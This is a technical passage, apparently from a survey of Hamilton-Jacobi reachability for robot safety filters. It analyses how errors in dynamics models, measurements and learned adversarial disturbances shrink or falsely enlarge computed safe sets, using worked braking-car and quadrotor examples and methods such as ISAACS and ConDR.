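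The network was compared with grid solutions for the car in 12 kinds of scene. In the nine kinds where no window held more than six obstacles, the comparison showed no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance and no collisions, and the network recovered 97% to 99.9% of the true safe set on average. Each of the six competing methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one scene. In the other three kinds, which were more crowded, merging obstacles reduced the network's recovery to between 86% and 94%. One cluttered scene had 784 false-safe grid points, all in windows with merged discs larger than any in training. A check during operation can flag such discs.

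No grid solution exists for a quadrotor with ten state variables, so recovery was measured against the states from which at least one of about 1,000 sampled control sequences was safe. PCR+ExactBC is a single network that takes the obstacles' positions and sizes as inputs, while the other baseline trains a new DeepReach network for each scene. Each table cell gives recovery and the collision rate.

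| Scene | Jang and Xiao | PCR+ExactBC | DeepReach per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% / 0.004% | 99.8% / 0.05% | 100% / 0.10% |
| Dense | 79.3% / 0.16% | 99.0% / 0.60% | 99.7% / 0.29% |
| Large room | 96.4% / 0.025% | 97.8% / 0.18% | 99.8% / 13.2% |

The one-sided training reduced collisions in every case, but its safe set missed a fifth of the reference set in dense scenes. The collisions behind DeepReach's 13.2% came mostly from its controller, which depends on the slopes of V̂, since only 0.7% of the states it labeled safe were outside the reference set. A safe set is only useful with a controller that can keep the robot in it, and simulated runs test the two together.

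### The model inside every certificate

The simulated runs, the Lipschitz constants and the residuals all use the nominal dynamics f, so the checks compare V̂ with the value function of the nominal model. If a car's real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, every check can still pass, because none of them uses data from the real car.

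## How an error in the dynamics becomes an error in the safe set

A designer assumes that a car heading toward a wall can brake at 8 m/s², but its worn brakes can manage only 6. At 20 m/s the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, while the model predicts 25. At that speed, positions between 25 and 33.3 metres from the wall are false-safe, because the nominal V is positive there but no control prevents the crash. A switching filter that does not intervene until the car is 25 metres from the wall will then brake as hard as possible. This reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 6 × 25 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

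| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance in the model (m) | True stopping distance (m) | False-safe band (m) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 20 | 25 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 30 | 56.3 | 75 | 18.8 | 15 |
| 40 | 100 | 133.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

The band is v²/48 metres wide, so tests at low speed can easily miss the problem. With the half-metre threshold from the earlier filter, this car would pass every test below 4.9 m/s. Brakes that are 25% too weak leave the car with half its speed at impact, since they remove only three quarters of v².

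Here the true brakes are known, so the error is easy to calculate. Usually an engineer has at most a bound on the model's error and needs to turn that into a bound on the error in V.

### From Hamiltonians to values

The most direct bound comes from comparing the two Hamiltonians. *HJ-Gauss* states that if they differ by at most ε at every state, time and slope, the two value functions differ by at most εT over a horizon T. The paper's proof subtracts one equation from the other in a way that is valid only if the Hamiltonian is linear in the slope, but the result follows from a comparison argument.

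Let V be the value function for the nominal Hamiltonian H, and let H_true be the Hamiltonian of the real system. Lower V at a steady rate by setting W = V − ετ. W has the same gradient as V, and W never exceeds g. Since ∂V/∂τ ≤ H,

∂W/∂τ = ∂V/∂τ − ε ≤ H(x, ∇V) − ε ≤ H_true(x, ∇W).

This is the one-sided condition that Jang and Xiao use in training, so W cannot exceed the true value function. Raising V by ετ gives the bound in the other direction. The argument also works at kinks, because adding a function of τ alone doesn't change any slope in x. *ConDR* (2026) uses the same comparison for learned value functions.

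No finite ε can satisfy the condition "at every slope" unless the two reachability Hamiltonians are identical, because doubling the gradient doubles both Hamiltonians and the gap between them. *HJ-Gauss* applies the theorem to a small modification of its own solver, where the gap stays bounded. For two different cars, the comparison above is enough, because it uses only the slopes that V has.

Those slopes also connect ε to the dynamics. If the true velocity of the state differs from the modelled one by at most δ for every pair of inputs, then ∇V · f changes by at most δ|∇V|. Taking the best control and the worst disturbance can't increase that difference, so

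ε ≤ δ × (largest slope of V).

For the car, let w be the pedal position, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. The model's acceleration is 8w and the true acceleration is 6w, so they differ by at most 2 m/s². Only the speed entry of the dynamics is wrong, so only the slope of V with respect to speed matters. That slope is at most v/8, or 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s, which gives ε = 2 × 2.5 = 5 m/s. The true car takes 3.33 seconds to stop, so the bound is 5 × 3.33 = 16.7 metres, twice the true error of 8.3 metres.

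The bound is loose because it uses the largest gap for the whole horizon. Under full braking with the real brakes, the nominal V changes at a rate of −v + 6v/8 = −v/4. It falls at 5 m/s at the start, then more slowly as the car slows, and stops falling when the car stops. Over the 33.3 metres that the car travels, V falls by 33.3/4 = 8.3 metres, which is exactly the true error.

### Following two trajectories

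Another way to get a bound is to start the model and the real system in the same state, give them the same inputs and track the distance r between them. The model error adds up to δ to this distance every second. Once the two states are apart, they also move at different velocities, which adds up to Lr, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. So r starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most Lr + δ, which gives

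r ≤ δ (e^(Lτ) − 1)/L.

If g changes by at most L_g per unit of distance, the two trajectories' scores differ by at most L_g r. The values also differ by at most L_g r, because optimizing over controls and disturbance strategies cannot increase the largest difference between scores.

With no discounting, El-Hajj and colleagues derive a slope bound of L_g e^(Lτ) at horizon τ. Multiplying this by δ and integrating over the horizon gives the trajectory bound again.

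The error can actually grow exponentially. The balanced pencil follows ẋ = x and stays upright forever if it starts at x = 0. A draught that adds 0.01 to its velocity moves it to 0.01(e^τ − 1) after τ seconds, which equals the bound. The pencil reaches the failure set at |x| = 1 after 4.6 seconds.

For the car, though, the formula is much too pessimistic. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, L is 1 per second, and the bound after 3.33 seconds is 54 metres. The formula allows for distance and speed errors that each increase the other, but here a speed error changes the distance while a distance error has no effect on the speed. Adding up the errors directly gives a speed error of at most 2τ and a distance error of at most τ², which is 11.1 metres after 3.33 seconds.

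The discrete version appears in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also covers random transitions. If one prediction is wrong by at most Δ and one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most K, then after n steps the error is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With Δ = 1 cm and K = 1.1, this allows 16 cm after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. With K = 1 it allows 50 cm after 50 steps, and with K = 0.9 it never exceeds 10 cm. The paper shows that K can be taken from the model or the real system, whichever gives the smaller value. This is convenient because an engineer can calculate K for the model.

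### Discounted updates

Discounting replaces the horizon T with a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Let V and V_true be the fixed points of the discounted update under the model and under the true dynamics. If the model's next state is wrong by at most η and V has a Lipschitz constant L_V, one update under the true dynamics changes V by at most γL_V η. Dividing this residual by 1 − γ, as in the earlier bound for learned value functions, gives

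‖V − V_true‖ ≤ γL_V η / (1 − γ).

*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) gives a similar bound for ordinary rewards, with the same factor γ/(1 − γ). That bound uses the average prediction error over the states and actions observed, so a rare large error contributes little. A safety bound has to use the largest error, because one bad prediction near the boundary may be enough to cause a crash.

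The 2018 paper calls the assumption of a Lipschitz value function strong, and for safety values it can fail. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proves, for Fisac and colleagues' discounted update, that

L_V ≤ L_g × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γK) },  provided that γK < 1.

If the dynamics never push states apart (K ≤ 1), V is no steeper than the margin. If K is above 1, the theorem requires γ below 1/K. The car with 0.1-second steps has K ≈ 1.05, so the theorem covers γ up to about 0.95 but not γ = 0.99. However, keeping the sign of V accurate requires γ close to 1. The paper adds that the bound may be weak for robots that touch things, since contact can make K very large. El-Hajj and colleagues find the same restriction in continuous time. Over an unlimited horizon, their value function has a global Lipschitz bound only if the discount rate is at least L. Below that rate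 the function is still continuous, but continuity alone doesn't bound how much a given model error changes it.

V can still have a moderate slope where the theorem gives no bound. For the car at up to 20 m/s, the slope in speed is at most 2.5 seconds whatever γ is. In one step of 0.1 seconds, the model gets the speed wrong by up to 0.2 m/s and the distance by up to 1 cm. Together these errors change V by up to 0.51 metres. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 × 0.51, or about 50 metres. The factor 1/(1 − γ) adds up errors over the equivalent of 10 seconds, although the car stops after 3.3 seconds. The bound does not include the bias from discounting, since both V and V_true are discounted values.

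### Unlimited time

The bound εT grows with the horizon, and a better proof cannot remove this growth in general. For example, suppose a point moves along a line with ẋ = u + d and must stay between −1 and 1, so g = 1 − |x|. The control u can take any value from −1 to 1. If |d| ≤ 1, the controller can cancel the disturbance and hold the point still, so V equals g and the whole interval is safe forever.

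Now let the true disturbance reach 1.01. It can always push outwards slightly harder than the controller can push back, so the point drifts outwards at 0.01 per second. The value becomes

V = 1 − |x| − 0.01τ.

The Hamiltonians differ by ε = 0.01 at the slopes of g, so the error is exactly εT at every horizon. The safe set shrinks by 0.1 at each end after 10 seconds and is empty after 100. With a limit of 1.0001, the point takes up to 10,000 seconds to fail, but the safe set for unlimited time is still empty. An arbitrarily small model error can therefore remove the entire unlimited-time safe set, so no bound proportional to ε can hold for it.

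Discounting gives a finite bound on the value error here, but it doesn't make the safe set correct. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the model error lowers the discounted value at the centre from 1 to 0.9, exactly as much as the bound allows. The value stays positive because a failure 100 seconds away has almost no weight. A filter that relied on this value would classify the centre as safe, even though no state is safe.

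Das and Yorke (2015), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, found similar jumps in a toy model of an economy. Each year's growth rate x, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines the next year's, and very high growth leads to a crash. Each year a shock of up to 0.05 hits the economy, and a government that sees the shock then applies a smaller correction to keep x above 0.5 forever. If it can correct by up to 0.04, the safe set consists of three short intervals with a total length of about 0.06. When the largest possible correction falls to about 0.0357, one interval shrinks to a point, and below that the whole safe set vanishes. A government that thinks it can correct by 0.036 but can correct by only 0.035 therefore has no safe state.

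Das and Yorke prove that, in this kind of system, the safe set can change abruptly only if one of its intervals has shrunk to a point or the gap between two neighbouring intervals is exactly twice the control limit. If the gap were any wider, a shock could push the economy to the middle of the gap, where the control would be too weak to bring it back to either interval.

The undiscounted long-horizon value V can be discontinuous, as in the pencil example. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also notes this. Where V jumps, its slope has no upper limit, so multiplying the slope by δ gives no bound.

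Some safe sets remain safe under model error. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) calls a system robustly safe if it remains safe when its dynamics are perturbed by some positive amount, the robust-safety margin, which may vary with the state. The point on the line is safe but not robustly safe when |d| ≤ 1. If instead |d| ≤ 0.9, the controller has 0.1 to spare, so the point stays safe under any velocity error up to 0.1, however long the system runs.

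If the controller can raise V at a rate of at least ε wherever V = α, the model error can't push the state out of the set V ≥ α. The exact value function often lacks this reserve, because the long-horizon equation requires H = 0 wherever V < g. V stays constant while the modelled car brakes as hard as it can, so it falls if the real brakes are any weaker. The more cautious barrier function p − v²/8 does have a reserve, because it is based on braking at only 4 m/s². If the true brakes can deliver 6 m/s², this function rises at a rate of v/2 under full braking.

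### Raising the threshold

The threshold correction for approximation error also works for model error. If V exceeds the true value by at most E, the filter raises its threshold from 0 to E and treats only states with V > E as safe.

All three kinds of error can go into E. *HJ-Gauss* shows that an error of at most ε_g in the margin changes the value by at most ε_g, and that this adds to the effect of the dynamics. Including the approximation error e of the solver or network,

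E = e + εT + ε_g.

If the brakes are worn and the earlier trailer is parked 3 metres in front of the wall but missing from the map, the exact correction at 20 m/s is 8.3 + 3 = 11.3 metres. The filter then brakes 36.3 metres from the wall, which is 33.3 metres from the trailer. This correction requires an estimate of ε_g, which nobody has if they don't know about the trailer.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the error in V is at most E, any state that a filter wrongly classifies as safe while keeping its threshold at zero has a true value between −E and 0. This bound limits the mistake in units of V, which don't measure harm. For example, a car 25 metres from the wall has a true value of −8.3 metres, and it crashes at 10 m/s.

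The band is wider where V is less steep near the boundary. If V rises by 1 for every metre from the wall, an error of 0.5 in V moves the boundary by half a metre. If V rises by only 0.1 per metre, the same error moves it by 5 metres. Multiplying the margin by a constant doesn't narrow the band, because it scales V and the error by the same factor.

As with the interval between checks, no single threshold suits every speed. A threshold of 8.3 metres is right at 20 m/s, but it is larger than necessary at 10 m/s and 25 metres too small at 40 m/s. A threshold of v²/48 gives the true safe set, but an engineer who knows the brakes well enough to choose it can recompute V with the right braking value instead. A fixed correction makes more sense when recomputing V takes a lot of computation, or when the size of the error is known but not its form.

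A state with V > E is safe under the best control for the real system, but the filter applies the best control for the model. For the car, both controls are full braking, but in general they can differ, because two value functions that are close everywhere can still have very different gradients.

In this case, V falls by at most ε per second in the real system under the model's safe control. If the filter switches to that control at V = α, then V is at least α − εt after t seconds, so the system avoids failure for at least α/ε seconds. For the point on the line with ε = 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 guarantees 50 seconds. That may be long enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as stopping a car, but not for a system that must resist the disturbance indefinitely.

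### Errors in the safe direction

If the brakes can decelerate the car at 10 m/s² and the modelled value is 8, the car can stop from 20 m/s in 20 metres but the filter requires 25. Every state the filter marks as safe is safe. The only drawback is that it intervenes 5 metres earlier than necessary.

If H_true is at least H at every slope that V has, then V satisfies the one-sided condition for the real system, so by the comparison argument it can't exceed the true value. V needs no correction, however large the gap between H_true and H. This one-sided error is also harmless over unlimited time, as long as the safe set it leaves isn't empty.

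Which direction of model error is safe depends on the task, though. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the model assumes that both can brake at 6 m/s². If they brake fully at the same moment, the model keeps the distance between them constant, so any positive gap looks safe. If the car in front can actually brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres while the follower takes 33.3, so the follower needs a gap of at least 8.3 metres. Underestimating the follower's braking is therefore cautious, but underestimating the lead car's braking can make an unsafe gap look safe.

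An overly cautious bound can also rule out every state. If the disturbance on the line never exceeds 0.99 but the designer assumes it can reach 1.01, the computed safe set for unlimited time is empty, although the whole interval is safe. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a difficult trade-off in robot learning. Generous bounds on the model error shrink the safe set and leave the robot less room to explore, but if the bounds are too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real robot.

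### When the state is incomplete or mismeasured

Everything so far assumes that the state x contains everything that affects the motion and that the filter knows x exactly. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. At 20 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop on the dry road and 50 metres on the wet one. If the state consists only of distance and speed, no function of the state can be right for both roads.

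Learning from data doesn't solve this. If half of the recorded transitions come from each road, a network that fits one-step targets averages over them, so it learns roughly the value for brakes of 6 m/s². It places the boundary near 33 metres, which is too cautious on the dry road and 17 metres short on the wet one. More data from the same mixture won't change this, so the designer has to add the road surface to the state or assume the worst surface.

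Delays cause a similar problem. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command, a car at 20 m/s covers another 6 metres before it starts to slow down. Predicting the car's motion requires a state that includes the commands that have not yet taken effect.

Measurement error seems easier to handle, because a bounded error in x changes V by at most the slope of V times the error. If the car's distance reading may be off by 0.5 metres and its speed reading by 1 m/s, a car measured at 20 m/s may really be moving at 21 m/s, which adds 2.6 metres to its stopping distance in the model. The car may also be 0.5 metres closer than measured, so a threshold of 3.1 metres covers both errors at the moment the car starts to brake.

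This correction isn't enough if the right control depends on the part of the state that the sensors get wrong. Imagine a robot rolling at 1 m/s towards the middle of a post, which it dodges by moving to whichever side is closer. Its sideways position reading can be wrong by 10 cm. When it is slightly left of the middle, the sensor may place it on the right, so it moves right. Once it has crossed the middle, the opposite error may send it back. It can weave along the centre line until it hits the post, though it could easily have passed on either side. Raising the threshold makes the weaving start earlier but doesn't stop it, so the robot would do better to pick a side and stick to it.

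The standard game can't represent this failure because it lets the controller choose u with full knowledge of the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) points out that perception error therefore can't be treated as one more disturbance in this game. Removing the controller's knowledge of the true state changes the game and requires a new value function. The paper avoids this by fixing the controller in advance. The control is then a known function of the measured state, so measurement error affects the motion in the same way as a disturbance, and the usual equation gives the worst case. This verifies the chosen controller but does not find the best one.

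*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (November 2026) instead uses a game whose state includes the robot's position estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. The adversary chooses the innovation, which is the difference between the actual and predicted sensor measurements, within a bound set by the current uncertainty. The analysis can therefore account for how the robot's motion affects how accurately it can estimate its position. The guarantee is probabilistic, and solving the game on a grid takes more computation because the state is larger. Fully describing the uncertainty in three variables adds six numbers to the state.

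An option that takes less computation is to keep the original state and measure how wrong the estimator tends to be. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the estimation error at a chosen probability, and builds that bound into a barrier-value function. The resulting filter acts on the estimated state and gives a probabilistic guarantee for the true state over a finite horizon.

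Filters based on barrier functions can also add a correction for estimation error directly to their constraint. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares three ways to do this:

- Measurement-robust CBFs give strong guarantees for the original safe set, but a suitable function may not exist, especially when the estimation error is large.
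- Robust CBFs can start from any existing CBF, but their two parameters stay fixed when the estimation error changes, so violations are possible.
- A version that adjusts these parameters while the system runs can, beyond a certain error, guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set.

A filter can instead enforce the constraint at every state consistent with the measurements. The paper describes such filters as conservative and hard to scale. They also need a single control that works for all of those states, but the best control can differ between two states only a few centimetres apart, as it does for the robot in front of the post.

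## Treating model error as a bounded adversary

Suppose an engineer knows only that the car's brakes can manage somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s². The standard defence is to let the disturbance choose the unknown figure. With w as the pedal position again, the model becomes

ṗ = −v,  v̇ = b w,  6 ≤ b ≤ 8,

and the disturbance picks b at every moment. Its worst choice against a braking car is b = 6, so V = p − v²/12 for an approaching car, which needs 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. If the real brakes manage 7 m/s², the car can stop in 28.6 metres and the filter intervenes 4.8 metres early. If they manage only 5, the car needs 40 metres, and one that starts braking at 33.3 metres hits the wall at 8.2 m/s.

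The same method works for any system. For every state x, the engineer chooses a set D(x) that contains the difference between the nominal model and the true system, then solves the game with the disturbance ranging over D(x). Fisac and colleagues write this difference as a fixed function of the state, d(x), which the engineer doesn't have to know as long as D(x) contains its value at every state.

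### Why the guarantee carries over

Let f(x, u, d) now be the model with the error as its disturbance. Suppose that at every state and for every control, the true system moves at the velocity f(x, u, d) for some d in D(x). The controller starts where V is positive and applies the optimal safe control u*. As the time remaining counts down, V changes along the real trajectory at the rate

∇V · f(x, u*, d) − ∂V/∂τ ≥ H − ∂V/∂τ ≥ 0.

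The first inequality holds for every d in D(x), including the real error, because H is defined by the worst case over D(x). The second is part of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality. V therefore never falls, and since the margin g is at least V, the system stays out of the failure set for the whole horizon. The controller requires D but not the value of the real error.

This argument needs V to have a gradient. Where it has none, the definition of V still shows that a safe control exists. The real error depends only on the current state and control, so it is one of the disturbance's non-anticipative strategies, and V > 0 means that for each such strategy, some control signal keeps the system safe. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) state the result as a lemma in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*: if the error stays within its bounds at every state, the safe set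 computed from the game lies inside the true one.

Enlarging D can shrink the computed safe set but never expand it. The disturbance keeps every strategy it had before, so the lowest score it can force stays the same or falls. The table shows the effect on a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking at the edge of the computed set.

| Weakest braking in D (m/s²) | Distance required (m) | Outcome if the brakes manage 7 | Outcome if the brakes manage 5 |
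|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 12.2 m/s |
| 7 | 28.6 | Stops at the wall | Hits the wall at 10.7 m/s |
| 6 | 33.3 | Stops 4.8 m short | Hits the wall at 8.2 m/s |
| 5 | 40 | Stops 11.4 m short | Stops at the wall |
| 4 | 50 | Stops 21.4 m short | Stops 10 m short |

A bound larger than necessary only makes the car need more distance, but a slightly too large bound left the point on the line with no safe state.

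### Errors that depend on the control

The brake error grows as the driver presses the pedal harder, and is zero when the driver isn't braking. Fisac and colleagues assume for simplicity that the error doesn't depend on the control, although they note that their results can be adapted to errors that do. This simplification is harmless for the car, because adding any acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² to braking of 7 m/s² again leaves 6 m/s² in the worst case.

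In other systems, ignoring how the error depends on the control can eliminate the computed safe set. Suppose a robot sits between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, and its motor is so poorly understood that the robot may move at anything from −0.2 to 2.2 times the commanded velocity. Commands range from −1 to 1 m/s. With the motor off, the robot stays still, so every position between the walls is safe forever. An engineer who ignores the dependence on the control has to allow an error of up to 1.2 m/s at all times, even with the motor off. This error exceeds the maximum commanded speed by 0.2 m/s, so no position appears safe for unlimited time.

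Wang, Borquez and Bansal keep the dependence by letting one disturbance add to the dynamics and another multiply the control. The game then has no simple solution in general, but it has one if each control and each error has its own separate limits, with zero in between. For one control input, let c be the rate at which a unit of that input raises V in the nominal model, and let s be the most that the error can change this rate. If the error bounds are symmetric, the optimal safe control is

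- the upper limit if c > s,
- the lower limit if c < −s,
- zero otherwise.

So the controller stops using an input when that input could either raise or lower V. For the robot between the walls, c is 1 or −1 and s is 1.2, so the controller switches the motor off.

### The objection that nature is not an opponent

Treating model error as an adversary assumes the most harmful error within the bound, though a car's brakes, for example, don't weaken because the driver needs them. Ganai and colleagues write that preparing for worst-case disturbances can make solutions excessively conservative, and they consider random dynamics a more reasonable setting.

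This objection is partly wrong, because the game doesn't require the brakes to have a motive or the wind to react to the pilot. In the car example, treating the error as an adversary doesn't make the safe set smaller than it needs to be, because the worst brake strength is the same at every moment. But if the real error is fixed, the game is too strict whenever a disturbance that changes over time could do more harm than any fixed error.

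A 1-kilogram mass is attached to a frictionless spring whose stiffness is somewhere between 1 and 1.2 newtons per metre. Failure means moving 1 metre from the centre. If the mass starts at rest 0.4 metres out, it swings between −0.4 and 0.4 metres forever with any fixed stiffness. The disturbance in the game can vary the stiffness, making the spring stiff while it pulls the mass in and soft while the mass moves out. Each swing then reaches about 9.5% further than the last, and the mass fails on the eleventh. The game therefore classifies the starting state as unsafe, although the mass would not fail with any fixed stiffness in the range.

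Here an engineer could solve the problem once for each stiffness and keep the states that are safe for all of them. That works because the mass has no control input. If it had one, a state might be safe for each stiffness under a different control, and the controller couldn't select the right one without the stiffness value.

A more common reply is to make D smaller where the model is better. Fisac and colleagues let the bound vary with the state, and Herbert and colleagues build on the same framework. Suppose the car's braking deceleration may drop to 6 m/s² above 10 m/s but is always at least 8 m/s² below that speed. The car then needs 31.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3, and 6.3 metres from 10 m/s instead of 8.3.

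Another reply is to replace the adversary with probabilities, but the result then depends heavily on how the error is assumed to vary. Suppose the brake strength is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 8 m/s², and the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. If the strength changes at random every 0.1 seconds, the variations nearly cancel, and the car hits the wall in fewer than 1% of runs. If each car has a fixed strength, the third of cars below 6.67 m/s² hit the wall every time. Model error is usually more like a fixed strength, so treating it as fresh noise at every step can badly understate the risk. One can also choose a D that contains the error with a stated probability, but that requires data from the real system.

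### Learning against a trained opponent

A grid solver can often find the worst disturbance at each state from a formula, but for larger systems a learning program has to search for it. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three networks together in a simulator: a value network Q(x, u, d), a control policy that tries to stay safe and a disturbance policy that tries to cause failure. The target for Q is the discounted safety update from earlier, except that the two policies supply the next inputs instead of an exact maximum and minimum.

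To keep the disturbance strong, the program updates it more often than the control policy, so the disturbance can adapt to the current controller. It also keeps a leaderboard of past policies from both sides and, for the same purpose, picks the controller's opponents mostly from the disturbances that win most often. Without varied opponents, the controller might learn to beat only one.

Even so, errors in the disturbance policy are more dangerous than errors in the control policy. A poor control policy makes simulated runs fail more often than they need to, so the safe set comes out too small. With a poor disturbance policy, the runs succeed too often and unsafe states look safe, because the minimum score over all disturbances is never higher than the score against any particular one. Suppose the car's brakes may be as weak as 6 m/s², but the trained disturbance has only learned to weaken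 them to 7. The value network then puts the boundary at 28.6 metres, and the car passes every test against this disturbance. If it starts braking at that boundary with brakes of 6 m/s², it hits the wall at 7.6 m/s.

Hsu and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to solve the problem on a grid of 91 million cells. They ran the learned controller against both the learned disturbance and the true worst one. Of the states from which the controller failed against the worst disturbance, 12% appeared safe in the runs against the learned one (the false-safe rate). The value network alone had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%.

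Their safety filter therefore uses the learned controller but not the learned disturbance. At each step it does the following:

1. Simulate the task controller's proposed action for one step and the learned safety policy for the next H steps, with no disturbance.
2. Compute a feedback rule that steers the car back towards this simulated path.
3. Compute sets that contain every deviation from the path that any disturbance in D could cause.
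4. Allow the proposed action if these sets stay clear of the failure set and the corrections stay within the control limits. Otherwise, follow the last plan that passed.

If the first check passes, the car stays safe for at least H + 1 steps against every disturbance in D, however badly the networks were trained. Each later check that passes guarantees at least H + 1 safe steps from that point. Safety for unlimited time also requires each plan to end in a set where the car is known to be able to remain.

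Hsu and colleagues tested the filters from 395 starting states against the worst disturbance. Filtering by the sign of the learned value kept the car safe in 94% of runs, and simulating against the learned disturbance kept it safe in 99%. The filter that covers all of D, with H = 50, kept it safe in every run but intervened more often. The proof also requires a bound on the error from linearising the dynamics around the path. Hsu and colleagues approximated that bound in the experiments by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%, so the tests don't quite meet the theorem's conditions.

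### How strong the opponents are

Training both sides at once can also fail to converge, because each keeps adapting to the other. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the disturbance learn faster than the controller, and the value network learn slower than both. The value network's update also accounts for how the two policies will respond to it. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a local minimax solution. At such a solution, no small change to the disturbance network would make it more harmful, but a very different disturbance might be more harmful.

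The tournaments show that a controller's win rate depends on which opponent it faces. In one, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Controllers trained by the ordinary method (the standard soft actor-critic algorithm with equal learning rates) won 80% of games against disturbances trained the same way but only 61% against those from MAGICS, so the 80% would have been misleading as a safety figure. With a different underlying algorithm, the ordinary controller did slightly worse against its own kind of disturbance (53%) than against MAGICS's (60%), so neither method reliably produces the stronger opponent.

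The same caution applies to *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which learns a robust safe set and a task policy together. It reports no violations on classic control tasks, but the disturbances in those tests were also learned. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS for a two-robot game with a 62-dimensional state. The opponent in that game really is trying to win, so the objection that nature isn't adversarial doesn't apply.

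An alternative is to compute the opponent's disturbances from the HJ equation. In *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solved the equation on a grid for a simplified model and used the solution's gradient to choose the disturbance during training. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the simplified model kept the six that describe orientation and rotation. They solved the equation for 21 disturbance limits, from zero to twice the control limit, and gradually moved training towards the larger limits.

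Against disturbances of this kind, which it had also trained on, their quadrotor stayed up for an average of 702 of 1,000 steps, compared with 253 to 287 for three baselines. Against random disturbances, ordinary training without an adversary did best, with 968 steps compared with 901 for their quadrotor. Results varied so much between episodes that the smaller differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

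A computed disturbance is the worst one against a perfect controller in the simplified model, but not necessarily against an imperfect network flying the full quadrotor. In a test with two wheeled robots, Hu and colleagues' trained defender caught the computed attacker in six of seven games but a human-driven attacker in only four. A perfect defender would have won every game. Seven games is a small sample, but the human drivers may have found weaknesses that the computed attacker was not designed to exploit.

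*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* attributes the instability of such training to the values, the controller and the disturbance all changing at once. Its method instead trains the controller and disturbance policies to copy inputs computed from the current value network. In the paper's test with the quadrotor and the gate, ISAACS marked 68% of states as safe, but the ISAACS controller failed from all of them.

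The paper also makes the size of D an input to the network, so an operator can choose it after training. On a small real car, the commands took about 50 milliseconds to compute and send, and the real controls differed from those in training. The car drove ten laps without a collision when it used the filter with the disturbance scale set to 0.2, but collided three times on its first lap without the filter. The scale covered the model errors on this track, but nobody measured those errors to check that they were inside D.

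### ConDR: a margin in the equation

Givens, Johnson and colleagues protect against model error in a different way in *ConDR* (November 2026). They train a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, as DeepReach does, but aim slightly to the cautious side of it. Write the residual of the network's value V̂ as

r = ∂V̂/∂τ − H(x, ∇V̂).

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, even though they have opposite effects. A positive residual pushes V̂ above the true value and can make unsafe states look safe, while a negative one only makes the safe set smaller. ConDR therefore sets the target residual to r = −ε wherever DeepReach uses zero, with ε a small positive margin chosen by the designer.

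The network's output N enters through

V̂(x, τ) = g(x) − τ log(1 + e^N).

This builds in both the starting values and the condition V̂ ≤ g. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three averages:

- max{0, r + ε}, which penalises residuals above −ε,
- min{|r + ε|, g − V̂}, which keeps the network from marking every state as unsafe,
- max{0, −(r + ε)}, with a much smaller weight, which discourages unnecessary caution.

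With the margin, perfect training would give a result between V − ετ and V. When the braking car is approaching the wall, the exact solution of the shifted equation over a long horizon is p − (v + ε)²/(2a). This is the value the car would have if the wall were also moving towards it at speed ε.

The margin also absorbs model error. Let H be the Hamiltonian of the nominal model and H_true that of the real system, and suppose that two conditions hold at every state and time:

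- r ≤ −ε under the nominal model,
- |H_true − H| ≤ ε at the slopes of V̂.

Then

∂V̂/∂τ − H_true = (∂V̂/∂τ − H) + (H − H_true) ≤ −ε + ε = 0.

V̂ also starts at g and never exceeds it, so, by the comparison argument from the previous section, it can't exceed the true system's value. Every state the network marks as safe is therefore safe in the real system.

The margin protects against any error within a given size, so it is more conservative than necessary when the engineer knows where the error comes from. Suppose the model assumes a car can brake at 8 m/s², but it can only brake at 6 m/s². The shifted solution covers this error at speeds up to 20 m/s if ε is 6.7 m/s, but the car then needs 44.4 metres of clearance at 20 m/s. Modelling the error as a disturbance that can reduce braking to 6 m/s² requires only 33.3 metres.

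### ConDR's experiments

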